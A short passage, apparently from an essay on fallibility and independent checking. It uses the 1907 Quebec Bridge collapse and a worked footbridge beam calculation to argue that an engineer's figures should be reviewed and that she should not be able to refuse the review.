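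These sums make sense only if the engineer allows that she may be wrong. If she gives her figure a probability of 1, she must think every check a waste of £4,000. Levi's reply in the weapons case, that the officials owed other people a justification, would make the check useful only for reassuring the public, not for finding mistakes. The firm can do better by making the rule before she starts work, when the depth of the beams is an open question even for her. The rule then doesn't depend on how she feels once she has an answer.

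It also helps if the person whose work needs checking cannot refuse the check. In August 1907 the half-built Quebec Bridge fell into the St Lawrence River and killed 75 workers. The designers had lengthened the main span without properly recalculating the weight of the steel, which was far heavier than they had assumed. In 1903 the Canadian government considered having its own engineer review the plans. Theodore Cooper, the bridge's consulting engineer, objected that this would make him a subordinate, and he kept the final say.

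Suppose the engineer's colleague gets 460 mm. She is still probably right, since the chance of a serious mistake in her figure has risen only to about 18 per cent, and she may well feel sure that the mistake is his. But 18 per cent is far too high for a footbridge, and the disagreement concerns only this figure. She can no longer take 400 mm for granted, so she stops work on the columns and the two of them compare their loads line by line.
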